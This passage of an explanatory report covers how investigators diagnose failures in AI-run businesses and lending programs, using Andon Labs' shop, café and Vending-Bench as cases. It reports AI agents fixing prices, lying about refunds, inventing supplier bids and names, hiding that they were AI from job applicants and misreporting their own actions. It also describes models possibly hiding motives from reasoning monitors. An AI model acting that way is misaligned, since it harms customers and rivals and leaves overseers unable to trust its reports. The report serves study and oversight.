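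SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported that Luna paid women less. Luna had hired only three people, too few to tell whether sex or something else, such as experience, caused the gap. An investigator could test this by giving copies of Luna the same applications many times, switching only between male and female names, and comparing the wages it offered.

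### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's account. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where staff expected them to explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept spoiling.

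Missing context explains the eggs fairly well, because Mona could not see the kitchen. It is a weaker explanation for the tinned tomatoes, since a model trained on text about cooking should associate them with soup more than with fresh sandwiches.

Mona also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back. Willison objects that the police and the café's suppliers hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. One barista told AFP that Mona messaged him at night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

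Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder Petersson (2026) said that the café had lost 6,000 (he gave no currency) in a few months under Gemini and seemed to be doing better under GPT. The comparison is weak because Gemini had managed the café during the busy, unusual weeks after it opened, when newspapers were writing about it. Petersson's profit chart also left out fixed costs.

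The switch from Gemini to GPT seemed to affect how the café handled requests for free or heavily discounted items. Gemini had accepted a request for a 99% discount. GPT refused to give a free item to an influencer who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers, although the promotion might have been worth the cost of a coffee.

GPT also made a subtler mistake when Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours. It looked at past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them. But the café had never been open at other times, so the agent had no data on how different hours would perform. Opening an hour earlier on randomly chosen days would have provided some.

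Petersson is more positive about vending machines. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doubted humans could do much better than the agent now running Anthropic's machine. He gave no profit figures in the article, and his company has since released a product for running businesses with agents. His view that simpler businesses suit agents better does fit the results from the shop and the café.

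### Newer models in a simulated business

Andon Labs also tests models in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. In the second version, each model runs the business for a simulated year, and the main score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, called Arena, several agents compete and can email each other.

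Scores have risen a lot. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average balance of $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, up from the previous record of $5,478, set by Gemini 3. Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,182, but it was competing with other agents, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

As the models became better at making money, some of them started to cheat. Andon Labs had told them to maximise their balance, and dishonest tactics did that:

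| Model | Financial result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Records or near-records | Fixed prices with rivals and lied about paying refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much worse than 4.7 | Fixed prices less often, with no other deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Also worse than 4.7 | Lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and proposed price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 against rivals | Invented supplier bids, broke agreements and ignored complaints that called for refunds |

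The last row comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, and the account of Fable 5's conduct comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Other companies' models also broke deals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Opus 5 met its objective in ways that harmed simulated customers and rivals, whereas Claudius had failed to meet its own and mostly hurt its own shop.

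It is unclear how far this carries over to real shops. Petersson describes Fable considering whether to withhold a refund because the customer was simulated and so couldn't be harmed. A model that behaves badly for that reason might treat a real customer better. At least one milder case has occurred in real life. According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna chose not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

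### Why did a newer model do worse?

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, which surprised Andon Labs enough to investigate. Its report, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), found that the newer model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, often left its machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run.

Andon Labs suspected that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 because of a memory problem. When an agent's history outgrows the context window, the scaffolding compacts it into a shorter version, and details can be lost. Any reasoning a model writes out before it acts also uses up space. At the "Max" setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, and its history was compacted more than twice as often. When Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 again at the lower "High" setting, it wrote far less reasoning and did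 much better, but still not as well as Opus 4.7.

This counterfactual test supports the memory explanation but doesn't prove it, because the setting affects both how long the model reasons and how much it forgets. Long reasoning could have hurt its decisions in some other way. Keeping the "Max" setting but allowing a longer history would separate these effects.

Memory also doesn't explain all of the gap. In his talk, Petersson offered another explanation, that Anthropic had dropped a part of the model's training meant to develop business skills. Both explanations could be true, but only Anthropic could test Petersson's directly, by training a version of Opus 4.8 with that part restored.

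### Repeating one decision

In a real shop, investigators see each mistake an agent makes only once, so they can't tell how often it would happen. Andon Labs now copies an agent's accumulated history from a real business at a chosen moment and runs as many simulations as it likes from that point.

Andon Labs first described the method with a radio station, another business it had handed to an agent. A Gemini model had played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

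Changing the model while keeping the history fixed shows that the choice of model matters for this request. A score of zero is less conclusive, because a model that plays the song one time in ten would still score zero in 25 trials about 7% of the time. The customers are also simulated after the agent is copied. When Petersson asked one copied agent if it was in a simulation, it answered that it was running a real shop, but this is the agent's own account of what it believes.

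### Checking an agent's account against its actions

When someone asks an agent to explain itself, the model writes a plausible reply using whatever is in its context window. It may no longer have the relevant records there, and its training rewards answers that satisfy the person asking. The *Safety Report* contains several explanations that didn't survive a check:

| The agent's claim | What Andon Labs or the records showed |
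|---|---|
| A script fills an Amazon shopping cart and waits for a person to approve the order | The agent had no such tool |
| A team of four named people reviews prices | The model's reasoning noted that it had no names, then made up four |
| It had found a safety inspection report and emailed it | There was no report, and the reasoning noted that it couldn't send email |
| A customer's $1,000 was a "major cash injection" | An earlier message had let him pay the $1,000 out of the $50,000 of shop credit he was buying with it |

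A false claim can be a lie or a mistake, and the two need different fixes. Better memory would help an agent that has forgotten something, but not one that invents an answer to please a customer. In the case of the pricing team, the model's written reasoning rules out forgetting, because it records that the model had no names to give. For the Amazon tool, the published extract contains only the agent's replies. These became more detailed as the questioning went on, and included the tool's name and inputs, but they can't show whether the model had any sign that the tool was imaginary.

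Andon Labs uses language models to monitor its agents because they produce too much text for people to read. Some models check short, overlapping stretches of messages as they arrive, and another reviews longer stretches afterwards. The company admits that the short stretches often contain too little history to show whether an agent is being truthful. A record of the tools the agent used is more reliable. If an agent says it has placed an order, the record should include a matching order. Lichtenberg reports that before a Fortune event in 2026, an Andon agent noted that it had obtained items it hadn't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

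An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't fully explain the cause. In some of the radio replays, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but the agent still played it. Andon Labs also warns that a more capable model could hide its motives if it knew people were reading its reasoning.

An investigator can test whether a model's stated reason for a decision is the real one. In one simulated run, Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal, reasoning that it was "risky and probably against the rules". The simulation lets agents report each other for unfair behaviour. If the model refused because it feared punishment, it should accept such deals more often when the reporting option is removed and it is told there are no penalties.

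Luna's description of its own job also needs checking. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and says it can technically fire employees. But Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal in August. One of the shop's clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

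The post was a reply to readers on an internet forum. One of them had asked for logs separating the agent's decisions from those of humans, but the post contained examples instead. With the logs, an investigator could count how many of a month's orders, price changes and shifts followed a message from Andon Labs or the staff.

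## How to carry out a diagnosis

The order of an investigation matters, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence that would have explained a fault. It can also increase the damage, as happened when Knight Capital's team removed the new code from its working servers. These steps suit most programs:

1. Limit the harm, if possible without changing the program.
2. Preserve the logs, the data and the exact versions of the software and its settings.
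3. State the anomaly as a difference from a benchmark.
4. List the rival explanations.
5. Find an observation on which they disagree.
6. Make that observation, or run a test that produces it.
7. Apply a fix and check that the behaviour stops for the expected reason.

Imagine a lender that uses a program to approve or refuse small loans. Over a year, its default rate rises from 4.0% to 7.4%.

The lender can limit its losses immediately, without changing the program, by reducing the maximum loan or having staff review approvals. Retraining the program on recent data might also help, but could overwrite the version that approved the bad loans. So before any repair, the lender should copy the program, its cut-off score, the applications exactly as the program received them, and a list of the decisions that staff overrode. Firms often lack such records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can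 AI be Auditable?*, describe an industry in which developers work on several projects at once and regard documentation as optional.

Whether the rise is an anomaly depends on the benchmark. If other lenders' default rates for similar customers also rose by about three points, the economy is a more likely cause than the program. The lender should choose the benchmark before looking into causes, or it may settle on whichever comparison makes the program look best.

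Several explanations could account for the same rise:

| Explanation | Where the extra defaults should appear |
|---|---|
| A software update misreads some applicants' incomes | Only among loans approved after the update, and mostly where the recorded income is wrong |
| The economy has worsened | Also among loans made before this year |
| A competitor has become stricter, and the people it refuses now apply here | Among new customers, more than among returning customers with the same score |
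| Managers lowered the cut-off score | Among applicants who would have failed the old cut-off |

The overall default rate could look the same in all four cases, so watching it for another six months wouldn't help much. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese e-commerce platform. When three similar-looking shoes appear among a shopper's top six recommendations, the cause may be missing information about which products are alike, an outdated grouping of products, a badly set threshold or too loose a limit on repetition, and each needs a different repair.

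Suppose most of the lender's extra defaults are among applicants who would have failed the old cut-off. If the new cut-off caused those defaults, restoring the old one should reduce them. But defaults might also fall because the economy improved, so a fall alone wouldn't confirm the explanation. If the explanation is right, the program will also refuse more people, all of them below the old cut-off, and the default rate among everyone else will stay the same. The lender can check this by restoring the old cut-off for a random half of new applications, so that both halves face the same economy.

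Kuaishou has automated much of this work. Language-model agents look for poor recommendations, diagnose them and propose changes from a fixed list. Each change must pass a retest on the recorded bad cases, a replay of past traffic, a human check and an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users. Engineers can reverse a change that fails. The company reports that the system raised orders by 0.71% in a one-month A/B test. That result shows that the changes helped overall, but some of the diagnoses behind them could still have been wrong, and people check only about 1% of the diagnoses.

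### What each level of access can establish

How far an investigator can get depends on what the firm, or the law, lets them see and do:

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That the behaviour exists, how large it is and what pattern it follows | The objective, the information used and often the cause |
| Transaction records | When the behaviour began, who gained or lost, and how often decisions turned out badly | Whether something else that changed at the same time was responsible |
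| Code and logs | Which instruction, setting or version produced a decision | How customers and competitors would have reacted to a different decision |
| Experiments on the live system | What a change does under real conditions, including people's reactions | Why the change has that effect, and whether it would have had it earlier |

Synchronised shopping, for example, showed that Instacart's prices differed between shoppers at the same moment, but not how the program had assigned them.

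Access at one level doesn't guarantee access at another. Researchers testing Facebook's job ads were able to run experiments on the live system without seeing any code, because anyone can buy an ad. A regulator may have all of a firm's code but no authority to experiment on its customers.

Transaction records are weak evidence about a suspected cause that always changed at the same time as something else. If a manufacturer raises its prices every December, its sales records can't separate the effect of the price from the effect of Christmas. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (Cadahia Delgado, 2026) proposes a system that recommends a price change only when the records support it. If the only problem is that prices have not varied independently enough, the system suggests an experiment. If the market has just changed, it waits for more data. If something is distorting the records, such as sales staff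 pushing orders to meet a quota, someone has to deal with that before an experiment would help.

In two simulated markets, this caution cut the chance of a harmful price change from 9.9% to 0.2% in one and from 35.7% to 3.6% in the other. But among products whose records were good enough to act on, the system still held back on 52% in one set of simulations and 87% in another, and it earned less than a system that always acted. In the market where it held back most, a rule that acted equally rarely but at random would have reduced the chance of harm to 5.0%, so most of the reduction came from acting rarely.

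### Replaying a decision

An investigator who has the program and its recorded inputs can replay them to see whether the behaviour recurs. A counterfactual test then repeats the replay with one thing changed. The lender could run last year's applications through its saved program with the correct incomes and count how many decisions change. A simple scoring program always gives the same answer for the same input, so one replay of each application is enough.

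Language models are harder to replay. Du and Chen (2026) explain in *Audita* that an exact replay needs the same model, the same versions of its tools and a server that handles one request at a time. Processing several requests together can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which alters the rounding and sometimes the model's answer. An investigator who can reach a model only through another company's servers usually has to repeat the replay many times and compare how often each result occurs.

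Suppose an AI agent receives a misleading message and shortly afterwards approves a refund it should have refused. An investigator replays the decision 100 times with the original message and 100 times with a corrected one. The agent approves the refund 30 times with the original and 10 times with the correction. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 31, so the message probably contributed. With only 20 replays of each version and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −4 to 44, so chance could explain the difference.

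The replays with the original message are essential because they show that the agent refuses the refund 70% of the time even when the message is left uncorrected. Without them, an investigator who corrected the message, replayed the decision once and saw no refund might wrongly conclude that the message had caused the mistake.

A replay can also mislead if the program has changed. Companies update and withdraw models, so the original version may no longer be available. This is the main reason to save it before repairing anything.

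A test can alter what it measures, so researchers switched off the pricing programs' learning before the forced price cut. Cadahia Delgado warns that once a firm acts on its price estimates, its price changes are no longer the kind of evidence that produced those estimates. An AI agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

As with the flash crash, a replay can't show how other people would have reacted, such as whether applicants refused by a stricter program would have reapplied with different answers.

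### Removing one component at a time

Another way to find a cause is to switch off one component at a time and see whether the behaviour stops. This works well when there is one cause. When there are two, the results depend on how the causes combine.

Suppose the lender's program misreads an applicant's income, and someone has also switched off a check that would have caught the mistake. Correcting either fault would prevent the bad loan, so an investigator who tests only one may believe that it was the whole cause.

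Now suppose the program misreads the income and also has a cut-off so low that the applicant would have passed even with the correct income. Either fault is enough to produce the loan, so correcting only one changes nothing, and a careless investigator could conclude that neither was a cause. To find the cause, the investigator has to correct both together.

Du and Chen grade causes in a way that distinguishes these situations. In simple cases, the grade is 1 divided by the smallest number of faults, including the one in question, that someone would have to correct together to prevent the outcome. When the loan depends on both faults, each gets a grade of 1, because correcting it alone is enough. When either fault alone is enough to produce the loan, each gets ½. These grades measure how much each fault mattered, and they needn't add up to 1.

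Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work. Ten components can be switched off in 1,023 different combinations, including 45 pairs. Switching components off also can't reveal a missing safeguard, so an investigator has to add the safeguard and see whether it would have stopped the behaviour. Du and Chen's method therefore counts a required action that nobody took, such as an order to stop, as a possible cause.

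### Comparing error rates by group

An average error rate can hide a program's mistakes, so investigators often calculate the rate separately for different groups of people or cases. The results depend on what they count as an error. The health-risk score looked accurate when researchers compared patients' costs, and they found its failure only when they compared how ill patients with the same score were.

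A gap between groups can also appear when the score is equally accurate for both. Suppose a lender refuses everyone its program labels high-risk. In both groups below, 30% of high-risk applicants and 5% of low-risk applicants would default:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk applicants | 20 | 60 |
| Low-risk applicants | 80 | 40 |
| Applicants who would repay | 90 | 80 |
| Of those, refused | 14 (16%) | 42 (53%) |

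The labels mean the same thing in both groups, yet the program refuses more than half of the reliable borrowers in group B and only about one in six in group A. This gap alone doesn't show that the program has a fault. It might still be unfair, and better information might help the lender find more of B's reliable borrowers.

A real lender couldn't complete this table because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of high-risk applicants, though this would lead to some extra defaults. Errors on purchased homes could similarly mislead Zillow, because people who accept an offer aren't typical of those who receive one.

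### Splitting a change between two causes

Group figures can help to explain a change in an average. In the example, the lender's default rate rose by 3.4 points while both the mix of customers and their default rates changed:

| | Share of loans before | Share after | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning customers | 80% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| New customers | 20% | 40% | 12% | 14% |

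The overall default rate was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.0% before and 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 14% = 7.4% after. To find out how much of the rise came from the mix, the lender can change the mix first and keep the old default rates for each group. This gives 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6.0%, so the mix accounts for 2.0 percentage points of the rise and the change in the groups' default rates accounts for the remaining 1.4.

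But changing the default rates first would be equally valid. With the old mix, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 14% = 5.2%. The default rates then account for 1.2 points and the mix for 2.2.

| | Credit to mix | Credit to default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Change the default rates first | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Average | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |

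The two answers differ because the gap between new and returning customers grew from 10 points to 11. Moving 20% of loans to new customers adds 2.0 points with the old gap and 2.2 with the new one. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley method averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Ten factors can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them.

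The method always divides the whole change, but it assumes that each factor could have changed while the other stayed fixed. If managers lowered the cut-off score, the program might have accepted more new customers and also riskier people in both groups. That one decision would then have caused the entire 3.4-point rise, even though the calculation splits it in two. The lender still has to find out what caused each part of the change.

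The split also depends on how the lender groups its customers. If new customers include a risky subgroup that has grown, counting that subgroup separately would attribute more of the rise to customer mix and less to default rates.

Shapley shares can also hide the difference between faults that are both necessary and faults that are each sufficient. In both of the earlier loan examples, each fault gets half the credit. But the lender can prevent the loan by correcting either fault in the first example and has to correct both in the second.

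### Which step made an agent fail?

Much of the recent research on finding causes concerns AI agents, whose failures can begin many steps before anyone notices. Researchers usually try to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a step as decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would have led to success. Several steps can meet this definition, so researchers take the earliest. This resembles the definition of a root cause and has the same weakness, because the earliest step may not be the best one to fix.

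The cheapest method is to have a language model read the log and name the faulty step. Du and Chen report that the best methods of this kind identified the right agent 53.5% of the time on the Who&When benchmark, but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better. The failures that researchers study also tend to come from older models. For example, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a test set of 184 failed runs, each labelled with its decisive step, from two agent systems that used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

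Diagnosis is difficult partly because logs are long. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a filter that picks out unusual parts of a run before a language model reads them. Across six existing methods, the filter improved accuracy by 11.2% in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and by 7.7% in identifying the step. Other researchers examine the numbers that the model reading the log computes internally for each step. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that these numbers do little to distinguish the step that caused a failure from the others, so they trained another program to bring out the difference.

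Investigators can rerun an agent to test a possible cause they found in its log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for such a test before anyone blames something in an agent's history for its failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a program that makes the agent repeat one step and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. Repeating a step also repeats everything after it, so an early step can seem important merely because more of the later steps can vary by chance. The program has a rule for this problem and uses the Shapley method when steps affect each other. Its developers tested it on artificial failures whose causes they already knew.

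Du and Chen's system, Audita, reports a cause only if a replay shows that removing it would have reduced the risk of the outcome. Each agent also signs its messages, which makes forged or missing records easier to detect. In tests on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as a language model that read the log. In simulated robot accidents, it correctly identified the causes the researchers had planted. It also assigned no blame when no one was at fault, while the language models used for comparison always named someone.

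The developers ran these tests themselves, and real businesses are less orderly. Du and Chen acknowledge that Audita can't detect influences outside the recorded messages. In a shop run by an AI agent, these might include a conversation between a customer and a clerk.

### Who can compel access

Most outside investigators depend on a firm's cooperation. Regulators can sometimes demand its records, as the SEC did with Knight, but their powers vary by industry and country.

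The main guidance on models for American banks is not enforceable. Three banking regulators issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance dating from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice, including comparing a model's forecasts with what later happened and checking whether customers or markets have changed. The lender in the example could have used both checks. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

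The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple rule-based software, so it wouldn't cover an order router like Knight's even if a bank owned it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

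The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data and methods from the banks that buy it, and recommends that banks monitor the model's results anyway. Monitoring can reveal that a model is failing, but often not why.

The EU's AI Act gives authorities stronger powers, though only over certain systems. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the deadlines:

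| Incident | Latest time to report after learning of it |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, because a quick repair might destroy evidence.

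Authorities can obtain the system's documentation and the data its makers used to train and test it. They can see its source code only if other tests have proved insufficient and they need the code to check whether the system complies with the Act. The EU's AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those within very large online platforms. Under the amended Act, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to make it cooperate.

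These powers may have little practical effect at first. The duty to report incidents has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, it is unclear which systems the reporting duty covers. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template before the postponement. Ordinary pricing programs and automated house buying aren't on the high-risk list, so cases involving them would probably fall outside the duty even after 2027.

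Insurers could use their contracts to demand access to a firm's records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers require a detailed technical investigation before they settle a major claim involving an AI agent. It also calls for governments to make companies disclose severe AI incidents. Some of the paper's contributors work for insurers, which would benefit from better data, but a firm that wants its claim paid has a strong reason to open its records.

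### Trade secrecy and disclosure

Firms often resist disclosure, arguing that their programs are trade secrets. A competitor could copy a program that took years to develop, and firms might invest less in new ones if they expected this. People could also game a program if they knew how it worked. For example, loan applicants might learn to give answers that raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Publishing a pricing program's rules would also show competitors exactly how it responds to a price cut, which could make tacit collusion easier.

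Secrecy can also hide bias or poor work. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that firms may claim to be protecting trade secrets or trying to stop people from gaming the algorithm when they mainly want to avoid scrutiny. They give the example of a CV-screening program developed by Amazon that disadvantaged women. They conclude that officials and courts should check a firm's reasons for secrecy before accepting them.

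Their proposal starts with error rates, which reveal little about how a program works. If a program makes many more mistakes about one group, or many more of one kind, the firm would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. It could still defend itself, which matters because unequal error rates don't always mean that a program is faulty, as groups A and B show. The proposal would help less with pricing, where there is often no agreed correct price to measure errors against.

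Disclosure can also differ by audience. A regulator might see the code, while the public sees error rates and applicants learn what information the program used. This removes much of the reason for secrecy, because competitors never see the code. In its order on Knight, the SEC explained how an unused function caused the loss but did not publish the program.

However, outsiders can't check findings that rely on confidential access. Verma and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results of their internal audits, and that the public doesn't regard such audits as independent. External auditors have more credibility, but if they start only after a program is in use, it may keep doing harm while they investigate.
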